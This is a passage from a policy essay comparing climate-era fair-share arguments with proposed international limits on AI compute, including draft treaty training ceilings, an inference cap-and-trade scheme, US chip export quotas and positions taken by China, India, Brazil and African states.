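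These results don't prove that people care only about money, since someone in China may sincerely believe in historical responsibility. But if sincere principles mainly determined which rule people prefer, one would expect more people in each country to prefer a rule that costs their country more.

Surveys about particular agreements suggest that principle matters a little more. In the summer of 2012, Bechtel and Scheve asked 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of invented climate agreements (*Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, 2012). They varied each feature at random to estimate its separate effect. Cost mattered most. An extra cost to households equal to 0.5 per cent of national output reduced the probability of support by 20 per cent. An agreement among 80 countries had about 20 per cent more support than one among 20, and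 one among 160 gained a further 10 per cent. How an agreement shared costs also affected support. People liked the idea that polluters should pay and that rich countries should pay more, especially if developing countries paid something too.

*Perceptions and underpinnings of climate justice demands*, a survey that appears to be Swedish, found an even sharper contrast. Between 76 and 80 per cent of respondents at least partly agreed with helping poor countries, but only 14 per cent would exempt those countries from cutting emissions so that their economies can grow. The Berlin Mandate lightened developing countries' burden in the way that voters in rich countries seem to like least.

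The best recent evidence for equal shares comes from Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*. In a 2021 survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries, dividing a world carbon budget by population was the most popular rule, and grandfathering the least. Among people in high-income countries who weren't indifferent, 88 per cent supported equal per-capita shares. A smaller share for countries that had emitted more since 1990 got 72 per cent. (The wording differed in Denmark, France and the United States.)

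Support was much lower, by 28 percentage points in rich countries, for a worldwide carbon tax that would pay everyone an equal income, even though it would distribute money in much the same way. One reason may be that the question about the tax stated how much prices would rise, while the question about the quota did not mention costs. People may also prefer a quota to a tax.

In 2023, Fabre and colleagues surveyed 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries about a scheme that would cap world emissions, auction the permits and give every adult an equal payment from the proceeds. Respondents learned what the scheme would cost a typical person in their country and answered questions to check that they had understood. Still, 54 per cent of Americans and 76 per cent of Europeans supported it. The researchers found no sign of exaggerated support in a list experiment, in which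 people report only how many items on a list they support, not which ones. When the researchers asked people to sign a petition, with the results to go to the head of state's office, European support fell to 69 per cent and American support hardly changed.

This seems to contradict Carlsson and colleagues, whose American respondents ranked equal rights last, but the two surveys asked different questions. People may support one scheme and still prefer another that costs them less. Paying every adult also avoids Posner and Sunstein's complaint that the money would go to governments. No one had yet campaigned against the scheme, and a slim majority of Americans in a survey is far short of the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty needs. Still, the result is evidence against the view that voters in rich countries would reject equal shares outright.

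It is more doubtful that appeals to historical responsibility change minds. *Capacity versus responsibility* (2025) found that people who thought their country had a large historical responsibility were more willing to give climate aid, but its experiments did not show that changing those beliefs would raise support. People who thought their country had emitted little were also more willing to ask for aid. The argument may therefore do more to encourage potential recipients than to persuade potential donors.

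### Fair shares in court

Courts have recently considered these arguments outside the negotiations. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (April 2024), an association of older Swiss women told the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little to protect them from heatwaves. The Court ruled by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated their right to private and family life, partly because it had never quantified a limit on its national emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise. The Swiss government had argued that there was no established method for calculating a country's carbon budget.

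The judges considered an estimate that started from a world budget of 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, which would give a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 1.5 degrees. Switzerland has about 0.11 per cent of the world's people, so an equal per-capita share would be 0.44 billion tonnes, which its planned emissions would use up by around 2034. The Court concluded that Switzerland was allowing itself more emissions than even this approach would give it. The approach is lenient to a country that industrialised long ago, because it ignores all emissions before 2020.

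The Court used the equal share as a test, which Switzerland failed, but it did not hold that countries are entitled to equal shares or bound by them. It set no budget for Switzerland and left the choice of measures to the Swiss authorities. The judgment concerns what a state owes people within its jurisdiction, so it gives India no claim against Switzerland.

In an advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice unanimously found in July 2025 that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. The court described common but differentiated responsibilities as a way to share burdens equitably, taking account of countries' historical and current contributions to cumulative emissions, as well as their capabilities and circumstances. It also held that governments are not completely free to choose their Paris pledges. Each pledge must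 reflect the highest ambition the country can manage, a standard that varies with its past emissions and level of development.

This is probably the strongest legal recognition that historical responsibility has received, but the judges listed past emissions as one factor among several and assigned no weights. They also said that a country's status as developed or developing can change with its circumstances, which makes it harder for China to rely on the 1992 list.

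On compensation, the judges held that the climate treaties do not displace the ordinary rules requiring a state to repair harm it unlawfully causes. They thought it scientifically possible to calculate each state's contribution to past and present world emissions. But advisory opinions don't bind states, and the judges found no particular country liable. A country seeking compensation would have to show a sufficiently direct link between another state's unlawful conduct and its own losses. It would also have to establish when the other state's duty began. The Court did not set that date, so lawyers can still argue over 1850 and 1990, as the climate negotiators did.

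## Which limits on AI compute would require national shares?

The formulas that developing countries have proposed in climate negotiations all divide a total among countries, but many proposed limits on AI compute don't set a total. Most designs for a compute cap work more like a speed limit than a ration, since a speed limit restricts how fast each car may go without setting how many cars each town may have. A country may have good reasons to object to such a cap, but it can't object that its share is too small, because the cap doesn't assign shares.

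### A ceiling on each training run

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote an early draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. Governments that joined would prohibit everyone, including their own armed forces, from developing, possessing or using any AI system that took more than 10²⁴ operations to build. Developers could build systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations if they showed they were following safety rules. The parties would meet at least once a year to adjust the upper threshold to account for better algorithms.

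Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, later drafted a more detailed agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and could use only approved methods. Governments would locate existing AI chips and move them to monitored facilities. Outside these facilities, nobody could run a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000.

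The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Training a forbidden model on an unmonitored cluster would therefore be impractically slow.

Neither draft sets national quotas. The limits apply to each training run or cluster, whoever owns it, so a country that can afford a hundred permitted runs may carry out all of them. This follows from the danger the drafters fear. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligent system, built anywhere, could kill everyone. If they are right, no amount of such training is safe, and every country's fair share, including India's, is zero. A claim based on population only makes sense for something the world can tolerate in limited amounts.

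### Equal rules and unequal positions

A uniform ceiling can still preserve an existing lead. Suppose Arland has already trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, while Besia's best model took 10²³. Both then sign the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. Arland keeps its model, because the agreement allows people to go on using existing models and chips. Besia may train new models with up to 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of what Arland's model took.

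For safety, the agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, which anyone could otherwise use to get around the ceiling. This would take away Besia's main way to catch up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, without the restriction, Besia could match Arland's model with a legal training run after a little over four years.

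Miotti and Wasil's version is harder on the leaders. It covers possession and use as well as development, so, read literally, it would require Arland to give up its model. In the real world, the rule would have applied to GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus, which *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) places at around 10²⁵ operations. Making leaders give up existing models would remove much of the unfairness, but companies would resist it far more strongly. Arland would also still have more chips than Besia, which would give it an advantage if governments ever raised the threshold.

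Indian negotiators would recognise the problem as what Saran called the "NPT Approach". Scher and colleagues openly use the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a model. In the treaty's preamble, governments affirmed that all members should have access to the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology, and both AI drafts contain a similar promise. Miotti and Wasil ask governments to work in good faith toward spreading the benefits of safe AI around the world. Neither draft specifies an amount.

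The United States and China would be the first members of the council governing Scher and colleagues' agreement, though others could join later. Countries outside the agreement would be denied AI chips. China, whose researchers did the most to develop population-based carbon entitlements, would therefore help run a system that preserved its own lead over India. India could ask for a seat on the council or guaranteed access to existing models, but it could not get a larger share of compute under the agreement.

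How much this matters depends on how dangerous uncontrolled AI is. If it could kill everyone, survival is worth more to Besia than catching up with Arland. But a government that doubts the danger will mostly notice that the treaty makes its present position permanent.

### When there is a total to divide

Some reasons for limiting compute do lead to a cap on the world total, such as the risk that a country might break its promises. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving AI chips in existence would let a government abandon the agreement and quickly start a forbidden training run. If countries dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Governments that wanted some of this protection without giving up AI altogether could reduce the world's stock of chips, but they would then have to decide how many each country could keep.

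Limits on inference could also raise the question of national shares. Limits on training are enough as long as existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues accept that if somebody trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments will have to control inference too. Governments might also limit total compute because of the electricity it uses.

Electricity is part of the motive for a scheme that Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, borrow from carbon markets. A governing body would give large AI companies free allowances for the power they use for inference, and companies could save or sell the ones they didn't need. Training would be exempt, because the researchers fear that a cap on it would harm the most advanced research. The allowances go to companies, not countries:

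allowance = operations the company uses × benchmark power per operation × adjustment factor

The adjustment factor is normally 1, but the governing body could lower it, for example for companies that use dirty energy. A company as efficient as the benchmark gets enough power for the operations it already carries out. If a company in Arland uses 100 units of compute and one in Besia uses 10, and both meet the benchmark, they may go on using 100 and 10, even though Besia has more people. If Besia's company instead has older chips that need 25 per cent more power per operation, its allowance covers only 8 units, and it has to buy the rest or cut back. Export controls on the newest chips could easily put a company in this position.

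Bornstein and Bedi considered giving every company an equal allowance but rejected the idea as unfair to a company like OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users. Under their reasoning, people count only as customers, so an Indian who uses ChatGPT would enlarge an American company's allowance.

The scheme is also a weaker cap than its name suggests, because allowances rise with the operations that companies use, so the total can grow every year unless the benchmark falls fast enough. The benchmark measures power per operation, so it doesn't reward companies for needing fewer operations. Bornstein and Bedi praise the Chinese company DeepSeek for getting good results with little compute, but a company that did this would get a smaller allowance as its recorded use fell.

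Their mathematics is more useful for the question of national shares. They assume that a company's performance improves as it uses more operations, *x*, but by less and less each time. Each operation costs *a*, and the company can buy or sell the right to carry out an operation at price *b*. With *k* measuring how quickly extra operations improve performance, the company does best by using:

*x* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1))

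Without trading, *b* is zero and the company uses more. Its allowance doesn't appear in the formula. If *k* = 1, *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.03, the company would use 10 units without the scheme and 5 with it. It would sell 3 units if its allowance were 8 and buy 3 if its allowance were 2, but it would use 5 either way.

In this model, the division of allowances determines who pays whom, and the price determines how much compute everyone uses. The same would be true if governments received the allowances and traded them. Agarwal and Narain wanted India to earn money from its unused emissions in this way, and a populous country with few AI companies could make the same demand about compute. The result holds for one year at a fixed price. Over several years, a company that expects its future allowances to depend on its current use has a reason to use more now, and Bornstein and Bedi's model leaves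 out this incentive.

### The American chip quotas

One government has written national allotments of compute into law. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 18 close allies could buy any number of chips, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Most other countries could buy up to about 50,000, or twice that if their government signed an agreement with the United States on security and export controls.

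Harithas calculates that the ceiling was 49,901 H100s or their equivalent through 2027. The rule set the ceiling in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the ceiling comes to about 790 million TPP. Every country in the middle group had the same ceiling, including India, Switzerland and Yemen. The table shows the ceiling per person, using rounded populations.

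| | India | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.45 billion | 9 million |
| Ceiling (H100s) | 49,901 | 49,901 |
| H100s per million people | 34 | 5,500 |
| The two ceilings added together and divided by population | 99,200 | 600 |

A Swiss resident's share of the ceiling was about 160 times an Indian's. India would have needed about 8 million chips to have as many per person as Switzerland. Harithas's figures imply a price of roughly $25,000 a chip, so these would have cost $200 billion.

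The ratio matters much more for inference than for training. Training a given model takes the same amount of compute in Switzerland as in India, and the finished model can serve any number of people. Either country could have performed 10²⁶ operations, the rule's threshold for the frontier, in under seven weeks by putting its whole allotment into one data centre and running it at half speed. An equal ceiling for each country is therefore less absurd for training than it looks.

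Answering people's questions is different, because the work grows with the number of people. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a typical answer from a large model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations. At half speed, 49,901 H100s could produce roughly 2.7 billion answers a day, which is fewer than two for each Indian or about 300 for each Swiss resident. Models that reason at length before they answer need more compute, so they would give fewer answers.

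A country could exceed its national ceiling. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips didn't count toward it. Neither did chips for companies that had met strict security requirements, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. One approved company from a middle-group country could install up to 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027, more than six times its country's ceiling. With one such company, India could have had about 370,000 chips, or 255 per million people, which is less than a twentieth of what Switzerland could have had per person with no approved companies.

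Because the ceiling was a fixed amount of compute, countries in the middle group would also have fallen further behind countries with no ceiling as chips improved. Harithas calculates that 50,000 H100s provide about as much compute as 13,000 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips, and that the equivalent number of chips would halve by 2027.

The Biden administration wanted the rule to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep frontier training in the United States and close allied countries. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, 2025) calls the rule a "global rationing system", but rationing usually divides something scarce among everyone, and the rule did not limit total compute in the world or in the United States. The allotments were also only permissions to buy. India could not have sold its unused allotment to Switzerland, and no American company had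 to sell India any chips.

The rule treated countries in the middle group as equals, as the UN General Assembly does by giving each country one vote. American companies that wanted the widest permission to build data centres abroad could put at most 7 per cent of their AI compute in any one of these countries, however large its population. Across the three groups, the rule was closer to grandfathering. The same companies had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and its 18 allies together, and Harithas notes that AI data centres were already distributed in about this way.

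Defenders of the rule often argued that few of the restricted countries needed so many chips anyway. Harithas replied that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from forbidding it to try. He expected some restricted countries to work together on AI systems that depended less on the United States.

BIS had set up a public page to track how much of its allotment each country had used, but on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule (BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025)). Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that officials were told not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The formal rescission came only in November 2026. The episode shows that officials can define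 a national allotment of compute in a workable unit, but it provides no evidence that they can enforce one.

### The limits and proposals of 2026

The United States formally ended the Diffusion Rule with its rule on data centres serving Chinese companies, which it announced just before the Shenzhen summit. The new rule's licence threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, is about 47 times the largest unmonitored cluster that Scher and colleagues would allow. A cluster at the threshold would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, so it is useful for running models but too slow to train a frontier model.

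Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that officials measure the threshold at a single data centre or across linked ones. It is therefore not a quota for China. Nobody adds up what Chinese companies rent around the world, so those companies could apparently rent at many unconnected sites and stay below the threshold at each. Officials will also consider applications to exceed it case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

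The same rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Commerce Department chose these countries because it thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up elsewhere (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report regularly. Brazil, which once tried to hold rich countries responsible for their past emissions, faces a new restriction on compute but has no allotment that it could call unfairly small.

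An earlier American rule may come closer to a quota. Since January 2026, officials have considered applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China instead of presuming they would refuse them. Exporters have to certify that there is enough supply in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports a "50% volume cap", presumably measured against sales to American customers. If so, China's limit would rise and fall with American purchases, regardless of China's population.

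Governments would have even less to divide under the calls to slow down. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed three steps, according to the news agency ANI: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the aim and also promised to admit evaluators. None of the three steps is a national quota, and the talks between the United States and China, which have centred on military AI and safety guardrails, have not produced one either.

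An agreed limit on how fast countries expand their compute could still create national shares without anyone discussing them. Suppose Arland has 100 units of compute and Besia has 5, and they agree that neither will expand by more than 20 per cent a year. Although both face the same percentage limit, after five years Arland could have up to 249 units and Besia up to 12. At those levels, Arland would still have 95 per cent of the total, and the gap between them would have grown from 95 units to 237.

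## Have China or other developing countries made such claims about AI?

No government appears to have publicly asked for a compute quota proportional to its population, or for a larger share because other countries have used or invested more in the past. Such a demand may appear in a little-noticed negotiating paper. But two of China's main statements on AI, a 2023 government initiative and a July 2026 speech by Xi Jinping, don't mention compute or use the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" from the climate talks.

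Developing countries ask instead for money, training, open models and cheap access to AI, and Chinese state media complain that the rules made by the leaders in AI protect those leaders. Some of this sounds a lot like Besia's arguments, so it matters exactly what each speaker wanted.

### A "new historical injustice"

Xi Jinping gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time on 17 July. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he listed AI alongside the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and asked how everyone could benefit from it while the divide kept widening. He later called for help for the Global South (roughly, developing countries) to build its abilities, and for action to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI", as quoted in Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation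 at WAIC* (2026).

Xi's words recall historical responsibility, but he was referring to a future injustice. Brazil's 1997 proposal and the Chinese carbon budgets both based countries' obligations on past emissions. Xi did not accuse any country of having taken too much or ask any to pay. He offered 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional and international groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. If China spread the training places evenly over 130 developing countries, each could send about eight people a year.

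Xi did not define "new historical injustice", so analysts have had to guess what he meant. In CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said that when Xi addresses the Global South, he is nearly always talking about the digital divide. Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* also took him to mean unequal access. George Chen of The Asia Group, another consultancy, thought Xi was referring to China itself, which was too poor to help write the internet's rules and doesn't want to be left out again.

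Rachel Adams, who heads an African research organisation on AI governance, compared AI with colonial infrastructure built to extract resources. She told CNA that inequality becomes injustice when countries have little chance to shape the rules, capture value or make real choices about the technology. By that standard, a country with plenty of chips could still suffer an injustice if its people spent their time labelling data for foreign companies. Equal compute per person wouldn't fix this, so the phrase, at least as Adams reads it, seems to concern more than compute.

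The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) reports that Xi warned that the concentration of computing power could create a new historical inequality. That would bring the speech much closer to a claim on compute, but the official Chinese text contains no such warning. The closest match is an eight-point plan that China's state planning agency released the same day, which according to CNA includes access to computing for developing countries. Access could mean renting time in a Chinese data centre, and it doesn't imply that anyone else should have less.

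Xi also described AI in the speech as the fruit of all humanity's wisdom and a treasure that everyone shares, which could support a stronger claim. The argument that nobody made the atmosphere doesn't apply to computer chips, but someone could partly reply that AI grew out of everyone's science and writing. That reply supports sharing models better than sharing chips, though, and Xi concluded only that governments should coordinate their AI rules and give the United Nations an important role.

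### Equal rights and equal rules

In October 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's general position in its *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which declares that every country has an equal right to build and use AI, whatever its size, power or political system. The United States had begun restricting sales of advanced chips to China a year earlier, and it tightened the restrictions that same month.

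Most of the Initiative treats the right to develop AI as a right not to be obstructed, rather than a right to be given the means. It objects to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI, to technological monopolies and to "unilateral coercive measures", which presumably include the chip controls. It also calls for assistance to developing countries, but names no amount or donor.

The right also belongs to countries, whatever their size. For carbon, Pan and Chen had instead argued that equality must hold between individuals, not nations, and China's large entitlement followed from that. If countries are equal regardless of size, India has no greater claim to compute than Switzerland. The American chip quotas treated those two countries equally despite their difference in size.

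Further on, the drafters ask for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries". In the climate convention, China and its allies had fought for unequal rules. The change makes sense if one considers where China stands in AI. Washington writes restrictions that apply to China and not to itself, so equal rules would be an improvement. Differentiated duties, on the other hand, would probably fall hardest on the countries with the most advanced AI, and China is one of the two leaders. (This is an inference from China's interests. Its officials have not explained the choice of words.)

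The phrase about responsibilities may still appear. The table of contents of the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists a discussion of the responsibilities of "multiple stakeholders", but that term usually means governments, companies, researchers and users, not richer and poorer states.

China took the milder part of its message, about assistance, to the United Nations. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2024), China introduced a resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building on 1 July 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus. "Capacity-building" means helping a country use and govern AI, from training officials to building data centres. China followed with an action plan for AI capacity-building in September 2024. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a research centre at Fudan University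 in Shanghai, lists the plan's five principles. The first is sovereign equality, so here too the equality is between states. When a UN commission on science and technology gathered views on AI in November 2025, China (2025) opened its contribution with the text of the 2023 Initiative.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in July 2025, calls AI "an international public good". Economists use "public good" for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, such as a lighthouse. Emissions use up the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon, which is why governments argued over shares of it. A published AI model more or less fits the economists' definition, because downloading a copy leaves no less for anyone else. Anyone who thinks of AI mainly as models that people can copy will therefore ask for openness and see nothing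 to divide.

But running a model takes chips, and a chip in use for someone in Shanghai can't serve someone in Nairobi at the same time. Two Fudan researchers, Cai and Guan (2026), warn in *The Differentiated Global South* that "free to download is emphatically not free to use", because adapting and running open models still takes chips and skilled staff. The public-good language therefore leaves out chips, the one input to AI that governments could ration.

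China's offer of openness may also have limits. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of China's leading models. Doing so would make it harder for China to argue that every country deserves access.

### "Self-serving" rules

The complaint that most resembles the climate arguments came in September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Two days later, the state-owned newspaper China Daily called the idea "self-serving" in an editorial, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The editorial compared the proposed coordination to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. In a longer extract in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*,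 it accuses the Americans of trying to blunt China's progress, win friendlier policies at home, and keep investors keen on American AI.

China's Foreign Ministry was much less specific. Asked about Amodei's view that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance and served nobody's interests. He did not accuse anyone of freezing the ranking or ask for a share of anything.

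Another state newspaper did explain how a slowdown might keep the current leaders ahead. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, says the leading companies want to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University says established companies can absorb the cost of safety tests and outside audits, but newcomers often can't. If the required checks cost $50 million, a company with revenue of $50 billion would hardly notice, but a start-up with $100 million to spend would lose half its budget.

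This is a reasonable worry about regulation in general and isn't specific to China. The newspaper quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI official, calling the slowdown proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour.

Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of somebody else's. He wrote that such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). This gave Chinese officials good reason to doubt that his proposals as a whole were neutral. But the quoted sentence is about the measures against China. The slowdown is a separate proposal, and Amodei said the world would eventually need China's cooperation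 for it. His Chinese critics tended to treat the two as one. A Global Times editorial excerpted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* describes the essay as a single plan to hold China back and exclude it from global AI governance.

A country that objects to a limit isn't necessarily claiming a larger share. When Arland proposes a freeze, Besia can reply that it won't accept one, or that it will accept a limit if its own share is bigger. Only the second reply is a claim to a share, because Besia is then accepting that there is a total to divide. The Chinese newspapers' complaint is much like Shyam Saran's about the "NPT Approach", but India also offered to limit its own emissions per head.

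One way to tell them apart is to ask what would satisfy the speaker. The China Daily writers object that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", and they resent American attempts to block China's access to chips. If Washington lifted its export controls and invited China to help write the rules, that would resolve nearly all of their complaint, even if American companies still had several times as much compute. The same goes for the experts China sends to unofficial talks with Americans. A participant writes in *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that the Chinese side is mainly concerned with practical matters, including the American chip restrictions. Lifting those restrictions would let China buy as many chips as it can afford, whereas a quota would set the amount.

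On the day of the China Daily editorial, a Chinese standards body published a new safety framework with a warning about "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up their own development. Chinese officials seem to share some of Amodei's fears but reject his terms for acting on them, and they have not said what terms they would accept.

China's tone at the United Nations is usually calmer. The study *Framing AI at the UN* (2026) found that China's statements on AI there stay largely separate from its rivalry with the United States, even when its language about American power becomes harsher.

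### India, Brazil and Africa

India has the most people and made the plainest per-capita claim about the climate. At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for something much more modest than a per-capita share of compute. Uribe Terán (2025), in *The AI Race*, quotes him as wanting AI's benefits to reach the places where capacities are most lacking, "be it compute power, talent, data, or the financial resources".

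Modi thus named compute, which Xi did not, but as one of four things that poor countries are short of. He asked for open-source systems, unbiased data and the sharing of expertise, and for governments to work together on standards. Nothing in those passages implies that Americans have more than their fair share of compute. (Uribe Terán works for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, but writes in his own name. He recommends international cooperation that takes in developing countries' priorities.)

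India has meanwhile been building its own AI. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, describes a national programme that supports an Indian AI platform and collects data in more than 22 Indian languages. Brazil plans to invest 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) in AI over four years. President Lula has repeatedly attacked big technology companies' monopoly of AI, whereas Brazil's 1997 climate proposal held countries responsible.

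Brazil's plan comes to about $1 billion a year. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to figures Cai and Guan take from Stanford University's AI Index. Private investors in China put in only $12.4 billion, though that leaves out state money, which matters more there. Cai and Guan use these numbers to show that rich countries with many AI companies have more influence over the rules. They don't go on to argue that the leading countries owe something for their head start.

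In Africa, more basic things than chips are in short supply. Only 23 per cent of people in low-income countries were online in 2025, against 94 per cent in high-income countries, according to UN figures cited by CNA. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in all of Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States. (They count only 369 in China, fewer than in Germany or Britain, so the number of data centres is a poor guide to the amount of compute.) Many of the poorest countries also lack the steady electricity that a data centre needs, so a generous quota of chips would be of little use to them on its own.

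The African Union's AI strategy ties AI to education, health and agriculture. Cai and Guan report that developing countries are mostly less concerned with catastrophes caused by frontier models than with uses such as public health and early warnings for farmers. These uses depend on running existing models, so these countries need affordable inference. Few of them are trying to train a frontier model, so a cap on training would prevent something most of them weren't going to do.

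Some policy researchers have gone further than the governments. In 2024, when Brazil chaired the G20, a group of large economies, they urged its members to agree on how to govern compute. Under their proposal, governments would invest together in open computing systems and regional data centres, limit the energy and water available to very large data centres, and compensate the communities and countries affected by them. Like a climate claim, the proposal combines a limit, a payment and an appeal to justice between North and South. But the limit would apply to each site and the payment would cover local damage, so nobody would receive compute or money because other countries had used more compute.

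The same researchers objected to devices that would let a foreign government monitor or switch off chips remotely, unless countries agreed to them by consensus. Such devices are one way to enforce a compute cap. Countries that asked for a quota would have to accept checks on whether they and everyone else keep to it.

### No common demand

Cai and Guan doubt that the Global South will act together on AI, as developing countries did on climate in Berlin in 1995. They sort its members by what each is able to do and what it wants:

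| Type | Examples | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Development first | Most African Union members | Using AI for development |
| Rule-balancing | The ASEAN countries of South-East Asia | Safety and compliance, partly by adopting others' rules |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the UAE, Saudi Arabia | Their own technology and rules |
| External embedding | Pacific and Caribbean islands | A voice through regional and UN bodies |

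The stronger countries tend to want competitive industries and influence over standards, and the weaker ones want infrastructure and finance. Cai and Guan therefore expect loose coalitions on particular problems, such as the price of computing power, open models and data in local languages. They recommend an international fund for capacity-building and contract terms that keep a country from being tied to one supplier. They think representation matters less than the ability to test models, build datasets and get computing power.

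Fudan University has some interest in presenting China as the supplier of these things, and the report came out at the same Shanghai conference where Xi spoke. But a propagandist would be unlikely to forecast that developing countries will not unite at an event where China was launching an AI organisation with 29 member countries, including Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia. That makes the forecast somewhat more believable.

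China's scholars and engineers also discuss access. Yao wants cooperation between rich and poor countries to move from technology transfer to "capacity co-building", which includes computing centres in the poorer countries. Jiang (2025), in *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors*, describes China building compute with the Global South through BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, wrote that everyone should have open and cheap access to the most advanced AI, in a blog post translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Like Pan and Chen, Liu is concerned with people, but he wants them to have the finished product and doesn't say who should own the machines.

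All of these requests depend on the assumption that the world will keep making more compute. As long as it does, Kenya can gain a data centre without California losing one, and it would be odd to ask for a fixed share when nobody has capped the total. Developing countries talked about shares of the atmosphere because the total was limited regardless of what they wanted. If governments did agree to limit compute, their interests would diverge in new ways. Dividing it by population would suit India well, but the UAE, with about 11 million people and a great deal of money to spend on chips, would do better with no quota.

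## What would an equal share of compute per person give each country?

Under an equal per-capita rule, a country with 5 per cent of the world's people would get 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. Population figures are fairly reliable, but published estimates of how much compute each country has now differ so widely that China would gain from the rule under some of them and lose heavily under others.

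As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (groups of linked AI chips) and China had 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. But the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) from CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, gave China 52 per cent of the world's "intelligent", or AI, computing power in 2020 and the United States 19 per cent.

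### Why the counts disagree

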